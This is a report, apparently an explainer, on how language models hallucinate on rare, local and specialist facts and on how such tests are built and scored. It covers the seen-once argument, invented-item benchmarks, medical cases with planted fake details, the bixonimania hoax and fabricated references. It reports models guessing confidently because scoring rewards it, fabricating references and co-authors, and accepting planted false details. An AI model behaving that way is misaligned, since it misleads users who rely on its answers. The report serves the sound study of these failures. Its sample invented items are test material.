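# Testing language models on niche, local and specialist questions

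## Why models fail on rare, local and specialist facts, and how answers are scored

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, factual questions of every kind, and the answers are much better for some kinds of fact than for others. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the country and its capital appear together so often in their training text. By contrast, probably few documents mention that the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case, was in Faulkner County. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a specialist question set that uses the measures defined below, gives Polk County as its example of a wrong answer about the farm's location. Polk is a real county in Arkansas, so the answer looks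 plausible to anyone who doesn't already know the correct one.

The location of the farm is a niche fact, meaning a true fact that rarely appears in the text a model learned from. A high score on general benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, is weak evidence that a model knows facts like this one. Those benchmarks focus heavily on reasoning, programming and widely taught knowledge, and the headline score is an average. When Jackson and colleagues compared models' factual reliability with their composite scores on ten general benchmarks, some models with strong composite scores had poor factual reliability. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranks below the frontier on general tasks, did well on factual reliability.

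### The long tail

Training text mentions some people, places and other entities far more often than others. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) used to train OLMo, a model with public training data. A few appeared extremely often and most appeared rarely, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Most developers do not publish their training data, so testers usually estimate rarity from indirect measures, such as Wikipedia page views or a paper's citation count.

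Models tend to do worse on rarer facts, whichever proxy for rarity a study uses. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the decline as non-linear. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which scores long answers about rivers, disasters and cars, GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on well-known entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on obscure ones. Models sometimes confuse a rare fact with a more popular one, according to earlier work cited in *RPDR* (2026).

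The drop can take two forms, which matter differently to a user. *Beyond Questions* (2026) separates recall (the share of recorded facts about an entity that the model produces) from precision (the share of what it produces that is right). Between the most and the least popular entities, GPT-5.4's recall fell from 0.387 to 0.242, while its precision fell only from 0.792 to 0.757. It stated less about obscure entities, but what it stated was nearly as reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 declined on both measures, with precision falling from 0.630 to 0.512. Counting only right answers doesn't show whether a model is stating less or is wrong more often.

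### The seen-once argument

Models that lack a fact often produce a plausible falsehood, or hallucination, instead of replying that they do not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how models are trained and partly to how their answers are marked.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses its first author's birthday as a running example. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the date three times and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

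The training half of the explanation applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training (predicting text) and not the later stages that turn them into assistants. A base model trained on enough text learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a thousand known birthdays don't help it predict the next person's. If that person's birthday never appeared in training, a well-fitted model can only spread probability across the calendar, and a date it generates will almost always be wrong.

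To estimate how often a model will face a fact it never saw, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. A birdwatcher with 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, should expect about one in five of the next sightings to be a new species. By the same logic, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The once-seen facts are used only to estimate how much the training text left out, and the model may have memorised every one of them.

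Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version without prompts or "I don't know" responses. The 2025 version allows for both. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the N training examples; m is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question (364 for a birthday); and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart, at one particular threshold, from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is also about half a point when N is a billion, but roughly 12 points when N is a million, which would eat up most of a 20% floor. So the floor is a rough one, and it is most informative for very large collections of facts.

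The result also assumes that δ is small. Training on text prediction tends to make it small, but later training can increase it, and a system that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable in a finished assistant. The floor does not apply to a model that can search the web and find the obituary. The result also assumes that facts follow no pattern, whereas many niche facts can be partly guessed from context.

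The seen-once share does not easily explain why models have been notorious for inventing references to works that do not exist. Published works tend to be mentioned several times, on CVs, journal pages and publication servers, so their seen-once share should be low. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the newer journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and suggest instead that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. They also report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between once-seen facts and hallucination.

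Models can also fail on facts that were in their training text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot produce on request. To test storage, they gave each model the original passage up to the point just before the answer and asked it to supply the missing fact. To test recall, they asked plain questions without the passage, in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

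The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. The gap in recall was much larger, with the model producing 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering cut this gap from 21 points to 12.5.

I would not expect this to carry over to the farm in Faulkner County, since court reports and council minutes are much less prominent sources than Wikipedia. But it does mean that one wrong answer is poor evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact at all. Testers do better to ask the question in both directions and record whether the model reasoned first. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, but GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

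### Why guessing pays

The second half of the argument is that scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, uses the example of guessing someone's birthday. A blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and an abstention has none, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

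OpenAI's reported results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show this happening with real models. Its o4-mini model got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

A rerun for the 2026 paper makes it fairly clear that o4-mini, the older model, led because it was more willing to guess. Under ordinary conditions it was again ahead on accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

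The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model with probability p of being right should answer only if its expected score, p − (1 − p)L, is above zero, which means p must exceed L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues want test-setters to state the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust. When they tested four leading models of early 2026 this way, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained from every question.

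It is harder to establish how much of the hallucination in deployed models comes from these incentives. Kalai and colleagues show that scoring by accuracy penalises caution. When Gemini 3 Pro answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but its accuracy also fell from 71% to 61%. They do not measure how closely developers follow such scores when they train and choose models. Even so, a test that ignores abstentions will favour models that guess when unsure.

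### Outcomes and formulas

A response to a question with a known answer can be correct, partial, wrong or an abstention. A partial answer is accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the expected figure is 24.8. In an abstention, the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Jackson and colleagues also count a response as an abstention if the model says it does not know and then mentions a couple of possible names, even when one of them is right.

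Write c, p, w and a for the numbers of correct, partial, wrong and abstained responses, and n for their total. The measures are then:

- accuracy = c/n
- error rate = w/n
- hallucination rate = w/(p + w + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − w)/n

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model asserts something false instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and uses the L = 1 penalty described above.

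Now take two models and 100 questions, with no partial answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | 30% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate | 30/40 = 75% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Net score | 30 | 45 |

Model A wins on accuracy and Model B on everything else. Which is better depends on what a wrong answer costs. With a penalty of L, Model A scores 60 − 30L and Model B scores 50 − 5L, and the two are level at L = 0.4. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than four-tenths as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer Model B. (These formulas treat all wrong answers alike; severity, the harm a particular error would do, needs its own record.)

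Each of these figures can mislead when reported alone. A model with 98 right answers and 2 wrong ones has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though a user would rarely see an error. A net score of 45 could come from 45 right and none wrong, or from 70 right and 25 wrong. Publishing the four raw counts avoids this problem because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

The term "hallucination rate" has no settled meaning. OpenAI uses it for what this report calls the error rate, which is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Under the definition above, the same counts give about 99% and 33%. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses a third definition, the share of checkable claims in a long answer that are unsupported. Figures from different studies can't be compared without checking their denominators.

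### Test settings and marking

A closed-book test measures which facts a model has retained from training, because the model has no web search or documents to consult. The test report should also record the instructions given to the model, because a single sentence about scoring can make a model almost never decline to answer, as happened with GPT-5-mini.

With web search on, the test covers the query, the pages returned and the model's reading of them. This is closer to how many people use chatbots, and search often helps a great deal. In three-turn conversations that Fan and colleagues held about law, research, medicine and programming, search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%. On research questions, search reduced that model's failures in the references themselves from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source it cited.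 GPT-5.2-thinking did no better on legal questions with search than without (35.6% against 33.5%). Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because it may return nothing useful.

Marking requires an answer key, and each question should have exactly one right answer. This is hard to arrange. Calderon and colleagues started with 5,000 candidate facts and kept about 2,200 after discarding any with a question that was ambiguous or had several answers. Keys also contain mistakes. Fan and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, so differences between models that score in the high nineties mean very little.

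Testers with thousands of responses to mark usually use a judge model, a second language model that compares each response with the answer key. This works well for short answers. When Calderon and colleagues compared a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro with one based on GPT-5, the two agreed on 98.2% of marks, though two judges can make the same mistakes. Long answers are harder to mark. The judge that Fan and colleagues built matched the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was sound, and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The sample was small, with just over 120 claims from ten responses about research papers, and took the two annotators around ten hours.

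## Tests built on invented names, works and facts

Marking factual answers is slow because someone first has to establish the right answer to every question. Testers can avoid most of that work by asking about a name, work, term or fact that they made up. For example, no animal called *Penapis lusitanica* exists, so any account of where it lives or what it eats is false. The right response is "I don't know of any such animal." Testers can generate thousands of these questions automatically, even in subjects they know little about.

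A test built on invented names, works or facts shows whether a model notices that it knows nothing about something. But a model can do well on such a test and still be wrong about real things that are obscure. In a small experiment within HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when asked about something invented than when asked about an obscure real work.

### Making up the items

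Inventing names is easiest in fields with strict naming rules. A species name consists of a genus and a second word in Latin form, so even an invented one looks right at a glance. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) swapped words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to produce 2,000 invented names of each kind. Names of restaurants, headphones and scientific discoveries follow no such rules, so the paper used language models to invent them. The models often identified their own inventions as fictional, so the paper rotated three models, with two proposing names and the third combining them. A chatbot is likely to score misleadingly well on test items it wrote itself.

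Testers then have to confirm that the item does not exist. Bang and colleagues checked the swapped names against the lists they came from, which hold more than 145,000 taxonomic records and about 250,000 medicines. They looked up the brainstormed names with a search engine. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a test hosted by Germany's Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, Münch, Safaei and colleagues checked their invented bacteria against several registries and culture collections.

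Checks like these can miss real items, because a database may lag behind the journals and a café in a small town may have no web page. The risk is greatest for local and historical subjects. One of Fan and colleagues' history questions asks who was municipal archivist of Port-Lys in 1564, and they describe the item as "extremely obscure or fabricated". If testers can't tell which, they can't mark a confident answer as wrong. Inventing items is safer in a field with a near-complete official list, such as bacteria, where a new name becomes official only once a particular journal has published it and the registries have entered it.

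Items should also vary in how realistic they sound. Münch and colleagues made 200 names by four recipes, with 50 names from each.

| Recipe | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | *Corpus magnum* |
| Real genus, invented species | *Escherichia phantasmus* |
| Invented genus, real species word | *Pseudobacterium coli* |

A model that rejects Blue Apple but describes *Corpus magnum* is probably responding to the style of the names. Half-real names are a harder test and are also harder to mark. *Escherichia* is a real genus that includes the gut bacterium *E. coli*, so an answer can correctly describe its members as tending to be rod-shaped and live in the gut. An answer that gives these facts and adds that the model doesn't recognize the species *phantasmus* is a good one, and the marking rules need to allow for it before the test begins.

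### Grading the response

A model can reject an invented item outright, say it has no information, mention the item as though it were real, or make up several paragraphs about it. A pass-or-fail mark doesn't record these differences, so testers often grade on a scale.

Münch and colleagues had each model rate its knowledge of each bacterium as limited, intermediate or extensive. The first of three prompt versions allowed only those labels, the second added "NA" for a model with no information, and the third also defined the levels. An NA or a refusal earned 3 points, "limited" 2, "intermediate" 1 and "extensive" 0. A model's score was its average over all responses, so a score of 3 meant that it never claimed to know anything about the invented bacteria.

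Of the 57 models tested, the best claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of responses, and the worst did so in about 65%. If claims of "limited" knowledge count as partial inventions, the range is roughly 0.5% to 92%. This second range is harder to interpret because, under the first prompt, a model could admit ignorance only by breaking the required format. If it followed the format, it had to claim at least limited knowledge and lost a point.

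The average score can hide large differences in behaviour. A model that always chose "limited" would score 2.0, the same as a model that chose NA for two-thirds of the names and claimed extensive knowledge of the rest. The second model would be much worse for a microbiologist relying on it. Publishing the number of responses at each level would show the difference.

Self-ratings are easy to score because a program can mark them without a judge model. However, they may not match what a user sees, since a model might rate its knowledge as limited and still answer an ordinary question with a confident description. There is some evidence that self-ratings are informative. *Comparative Assessment of Large Language Models for Microbial Phenotype Annotation*, which covered more than 50 models and real microbes, found that higher self-reported confidence went with higher accuracy. Its models included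 Claude Sonnet 4 and the GPT-5 family. The Helmholtz test is close to it in subject and size, which suggests that it drew on a similar list of models. If so, the best Helmholtz scores belong to models from about 2025.

The alternative is to let the model answer freely and have a judge model assess the response. Bang and colleagues used ten wordings, such as a request to describe the item, and had a judge decide whether each response treated the item as real. The proportion that did is what they call the false acceptance rate, which for invented items is the same as the error rate. If the marker counts abstentions as correct, the hallucination rate is uninformative here, because its denominator includes only wrong responses and the rate is always 100%.

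### Inventions slipped into a longer prompt

In ordinary use, a false detail is more likely to appear in passing, perhaps in a patient's notes or a half-remembered lecture, than as the subject of a direct question, like the invented name *Corpus magnum*. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested how models handle such details using 300 short patient cases written for the study and checked by physicians. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives "cardiac spiral sign" as an example. If a model elaborated on the invented detail, the researchers counted the case as a hallucination. Their hallucination rate is therefore a share of all cases and corresponds to the false acceptance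 rate.

Six models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. The researchers then added a caution to the prompt. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from the team's own institution, Mount Sinai, describes the caution as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. With it, the average rate across the six models fell from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. The published range evidently leaves out the runs with the caution. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable wording, produced no significant improvement, so random variation in wording does not explain the errors.

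GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the paper from August 2025, so these percentages should not be read as describing current models. The same group soon ran the test on GPT-5, which came out that month. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a cautionary prompt, GPT-5's figure fell to 7.67%. This appears to be the latest direct repeat, and it is more than a year behind today's leading models. A 2026 study from Mount Sinai tested a wider range of false medical statements, with over 3 million queries to 20 models. According to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, the study found that false statements were especially likely to mislead models when written in professional clinical language.

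GPT-5's drop from 65% to under 8% suggests that it could detect most of the inventions but accepted them by default. Part of the problem may be that a model trained to be helpful treats whatever the user writes as settled and carries out the request. But the caution may instead have made GPT-5 more likely to reject anything unfamiliar, including real but rare tests and signs. The original 300 cases can't distinguish between these explanations because every case contained an invention. A second set of cases, each with a rare but real finding in place of the invented one, would show how often the caution makes a model reject something true.

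*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review published in 2026, classes the 300 cases as unlike real-world use because the misinformation is deliberate. This seems a fair objection to treating 66% as a forecast of errors in a clinic, where few notes contain an invented disease. It is less persuasive against using the cases as a stress test, as the Mount Sinai researchers recommend, because a mistyped or misremembered term can give a model the same kind of false detail by accident.

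Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, introduces the invention during a conversation. The model first receives a text about a textbook concept, such as natural selection or Newton's second law. Baxi cuts the text to one of five lengths, from the whole passage down to nothing. A second model, GPT-5.1, then acts as interviewer for five turns:

1. It asks for the central idea.
2. It asks for a concrete example.
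3. It asks for a checkable detail, such as a date or name.
4. It introduces an invented expert or claim and asks for a comment. One such expert is "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology".
5. It follows up, to see whether a model that accepted the invention will add to it.

Baxi ran this test with nine models and eight concepts, in 360 conversations. Three judge models scored each response for factual accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average for the fourth turn fell below 0.5 in 18% of conversations. The judges were told to assess accuracy in general, so a response could earn a decent score for explaining natural selection correctly while discussing Professor Vance as a real person. The 18% therefore isn't quite a false acceptance rate.

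The order of the questions is useful because the model has shown what it knows about the concept by the fourth turn, so ignorance of the subject is a less likely reason for accepting the professor. Baxi acknowledges that politeness is still a possible reason, and proposes varying how forcefully the interviewer asserts the claim and trying an instruction that puts accuracy first.

The overall ranking that Baxi builds from the test is harder to trust. Baxi reports that accuracy on the fourth turn strongly predicts a model's "Comprehension Integrity" index, but the correlation is negative (−0.817), so models with more accurate fourth-turn answers tended to score lower. This may be partly because the index formula divides by a sum that includes a measure of factual accuracy. Baxi's index classes GPT-5 as "brittle" and o4-mini as the most robust of the nine models, although GPT-5 gave fluent but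 inaccurate answers only 4% of the time, against 14% for o4-mini. Baxi got nearly the same ranking after recalculating the index without the fourth turn, which shows that the correlation isn't simply double counting but doesn't explain why accuracy should count against a model. Testers could use the same five turns and report the fourth-turn results without the index.

### Why the test needs real items too

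A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would be useless, but it would score a perfect 3 on the Helmholtz scale and have a false acceptance rate of zero. Any test built on invented items therefore needs real items as controls, mixed in at random and asked about in the same words.

One simple way to combine the two results is to subtract one rate from the other:

gap = share of real items the model answers − share of invented items it accepts

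The gap is 0 for a model that refuses everything (0 − 0) and for one that answers everything (100 − 100). Only a model that treats real and invented items differently has a large gap.

Bang and colleagues' results show how much this matters. Besides the invented names, they gave 13 models 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, which they assume was in the models' training data. The table shows four of the models, with the gap calculated from the published rates.

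| Model | Answered real questions | Accepted invented names | Gap (points) | Correct on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 13% | 4 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43% | 7% | 36 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 86% | 6 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 42% | 54 | 53% |

The small Llama-3.1-8B had the second-best result of all 13 models on invented names, but it also got the fewest real questions right because it declined to answer 83% of them. Mistral-7B answers nearly everything and had the worst false acceptance rate. The two models have almost the same gap, and neither does much to separate real things from inventions.

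These gaps are only approximate, because the real questions ask for one precise fact, such as who replaced General MacArthur in 1951, while the invented items come with an open request for information. A model might well decline the first kind and attempt the second. The models are also from 2024, so the table is more useful for its method than as a guide to current products.

The last column reflects wrong answers to real questions, which the gap leaves out. Telling whether something exists is a different skill from knowing facts about it. GPT-4o was the best of the four at treating real and invented items differently, but it got about 43% of the real questions wrong, compared with about 12% for Llama-3.1-405B. Llama-3.1-405B has the higher net score, about 20 compared with about 9 for GPT-4o.

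As a different kind of control, Münch and colleagues asked the models to rate their knowledge of thousands of real bacterial species and compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each species. A well-calibrated model should rate its knowledge as extensive for *Bacillus subtilis*, which has a huge literature, and as limited for a species with a handful of results. This comparison would expose a model that gives every species a low rating, but it doesn't test whether the model's information about the bacteria is correct.

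### Invented items against obscure ones

Whether a model that passes on inventions can be trusted on niche facts is a question that Fan and colleagues tested directly, in a side experiment to HalluHard's main benchmark of long, cited answers. They wrote 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Three groups covered geography, history and science, and consisted of inventions or extremely obscure details. The other four groups allow a proper comparison:

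- artworks by lesser-known artists that local galleries had exhibited
- invented artworks
- research papers with fewer than 50 citations
- invented research papers

The real and invented works went into the same question templates. Questions about papers covered the authors, their institution, the year, the journal and the DOI (a permanent identifier assigned by the publisher). Questions about artworks covered details such as the artist, date and medium. One real paper in the set is about choosing donors of COVID-19 plasma and had six citations. Its invented counterparts include "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", which sounds just as much like a real paper.

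In both art and research, models were more likely to abstain when the work was invented and more likely to hallucinate when it was real but obscure. Testing only on invented works would have made the models look better than they were.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the traces that real works leave in training text. An invented title matches nothing in that text, so it is fairly easy for a model to recognise as unfamiliar. An obscure real title may have appeared a few times, so it seems familiar even if the model never learned who wrote it. The model then has some chance of guessing correctly, and models have an incentive to guess.

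A model's score on invented papers may not predict its error rate on obscure real ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model answers when a title is familiar and abstains when it isn't. Asked who wrote each of 100 invented papers, it abstains every time, so its false acceptance rate is 0%. Asked the same about 100 obscure real papers, it finds 70 of the titles familiar. It answers all 70 but remembers the correct authors for only 20, so 50 of its answers are wrong and its error rate on niche facts is 50%.

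With only 50 questions in a group, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment can detect a large difference but not measure a small one. The invented works may also have been too easy to spot. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte reads like something a chatbot would make up, and Bang and colleagues found that models are good at recognising names they made up themselves. If that happened here, more convincing inventions would narrow the difference, but the models would be no more reliable on the obscure real works that people look up.

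The effect of reasoning before answering varied by model. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning, especially on niche items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. So how much results differ between invented and obscure items depends on the model and its settings, and testers would need to measure the difference again for each new combination.

In the medical cases, by contrast, models accepted inventions more than half the time. Much of the difference probably comes from how central the invention is to the prompt. When the whole question is about one painting, a model that doesn't recognise the title has nothing else to base an answer on. A patient's case contains plenty of real symptoms, so the model can write a plausible answer without questioning the invented detail. The medical tests also used older models. None of these studies put the same invented items into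 both kinds of prompt, which would test whether the prompt explains the difference.

A tester learns more when a model fails on an invented item than when it passes. If a model makes up details about a non-existent bacterium, there is little reason to expect it to stop when the bacterium is real but little studied. Declining shows only that the model detected an unfamiliar name. To learn how it handles niche facts, the tester has to ask about real ones and find the right answers, a step that invented items avoid.

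### When an invention gets published

An invented item is a clean test only until someone writes about it as if it were real or explains that it isn't. Bixonimania, a made-up medical condition, shows how quickly that can happen. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented it with her team. It supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who look at screens too much. In early 2024 the team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it.

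A careful reader could tell that the papers on bixonimania, an invented disease, were fake. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper states that it is made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some chatbots brought it up when users described symptoms without naming it.

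When a model describes an unpublished invention such as *Corpus magnum*, it has no source and makes up the content. For bixonimania, the chatbots repeated an existing source despite the jokes in it, so the experiment tested how well they judge evidence. It leaves open how the text reached them. Osmanovic Thunström presents the case as a lesson in how training data shapes a model's output, but a few months is a short time for new text to get into a finished model. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, so live web search probably explains at least some of the answers. Testing the same models with search switched off would have separated the effect of training data from that of search.

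*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India were also fooled and cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Testers who plant a false claim in the literature can't control who relies on it. For most purposes they don't need to plant one, since an invented name works well as a test without being published.

Bixonimania no longer works as an invented test item because it is now a well-known hoax. The preprint server has removed the papers, news outlets have covered the hoax, and the fake disease has its own Wikipedia page. A model that correctly says bixonimania isn't real may be repeating one of those articles, so its answer doesn't show how it would respond to an invented disease it had never read about.

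The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever researchers publish their test items. After the results of the medical tests came out, a HealthDay news story named "Helkand Disease", one of the inventions in those tests, and explained that it was fake, so a chatbot with web search can now look up the answer. Bang and colleagues avoid a fixed list by generating new names for each evaluation. Testers who need to compare models over several months can instead keep a private list and search for every name again before each run. They should also record the date and whether the model had web access.

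## Tests that ask a model to supply references

A reference gives a title, a list of authors, a journal, a year and usually an identifier such as a DOI. A tester can check each of these against a public index without knowing the subject. PubMed indexes biomedical papers, and Crossref keeps records for many publishers' DOIs. Someone who couldn't judge a claim about brain swelling can still find out quickly that the paper cited for it doesn't exist. Unlike questions about invented items, requests for references therefore test a model on real, obscure material, and the tester doesn't have to write an answer key first.

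### Filling gaps in published papers

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it in full. The models, released by eight developers between March 2023 and May 2026, all worked closed-book. Two versions of the prompt and repeated runs produced 24,518 usable responses.

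A program looked up every title in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. It compared each title with those it found, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. A score of 0.90 or more counted as a possible match, which a person then checked. Each response went into one of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Share of responses |
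|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper and at least one identifier leads to that paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches nothing in the four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refuses to supply a reference | 1.7% |

The overall fabrication rate of 55.4% depends heavily on which models the team chose. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, with the highest from Ministral 3B, a very small model. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated. The overall rate is also less precise than one would expect from the number of responses, because they all come from the same 69 passages. Its 95% confidence interval is 50.2% to 60.5%.

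The passages were also unusual, because in 50 of the 69 the reference that the team removed was itself a fabricated one from a published paper. The other 19 had real references. So most of the gaps have no known right answer, and for some there may be no paper that fits. If these gaps are harder to fill than ordinary ones, 55.4% is too high a forecast for everyday writing. The titles the models gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to those of the published fabrications, so the models were mostly making up new references rather than repeating published ones.

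### Real papers with invented co-authors

A verifiable reference can still contain mistakes. Of the 7,581 verifiable references, 97.1% gave the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% of those that named individual authors listed them correctly. To pass, the names had to match the real authors' surnames and first initials in order, starting from the first author. For a paper by Lee, Okafor and Brandt, "Lee et al." would pass, but "Lee, Martin and Brandt" would fail.

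In most of the failures, the model named the right first author but invented the co-authors. One likely reason is that the first author's name appears wherever another paper cites the work, while the full list may appear only in the paper itself and a few databases. The co-authors' names would then be niche facts even when the paper is fairly well known.

Checking only whether a paper exists would hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references in 77.6% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%. But Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of responses, the best result of any model, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.9%. Across all models, 14.9% of responses were right in every field, compared with 31.8% for the 2026 models.

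### What happens when a model declines

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses. It also declined 52.1% of the time, so it supplied a reference in only 47.9% of responses. Its fabrication rate among the references it did supply was

10.2 / (100 − 52.1) = 21.3%

Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of all its responses and declined to supply one in fewer than 3%, so at most about 13.4% of the references it supplied were fabricated. Opus 4.8 ranks best on the share of all responses that were fabricated, but behind Sonnet 4.5 on the share of supplied references.

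A request to Opus 4.8 has a 10.2% chance of ending in a fabricated reference. When the model does give a reference, the chance that it is fabricated is 21.3%, so this is the figure a reader needs when judging a reference they already have.

Whether Opus 4.8's extra caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fabricated reference does. Opus 4.8 named a real paper in 37.7% of its responses, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in at least 84%. If a real paper earns one point and a fabricated one loses L points, Opus 4.8 scores higher only when L is above roughly 17. A researcher who looks up every reference loses only a few minutes to a fake and should prefer Sonnet 4.5. A penalty above 17 is easier to justify for a reading list that nobody will check.

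This comparison is a little unfair to both models. If Opus 4.8 declined the hardest passages, its 21.3% comes from an easier set than Sonnet 4.5's 13%, and a fairer comparison would use only the passages that both models answered. But declining may have been the best response to a gap that no real paper fits, and it earns no credit, while Sonnet 4.5 could earn credit there by naming any real paper, even an irrelevant one.

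### Letting the model choose the papers

A simpler test is to ask a model for a list of papers on a topic. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten small and mid-tier models about 25 topics in each of four fields and checked 69,557 citations against three indexes. One version of the prompt, which Naser calls "seminal", asked for the most important and influential papers on the topic. The other asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025.

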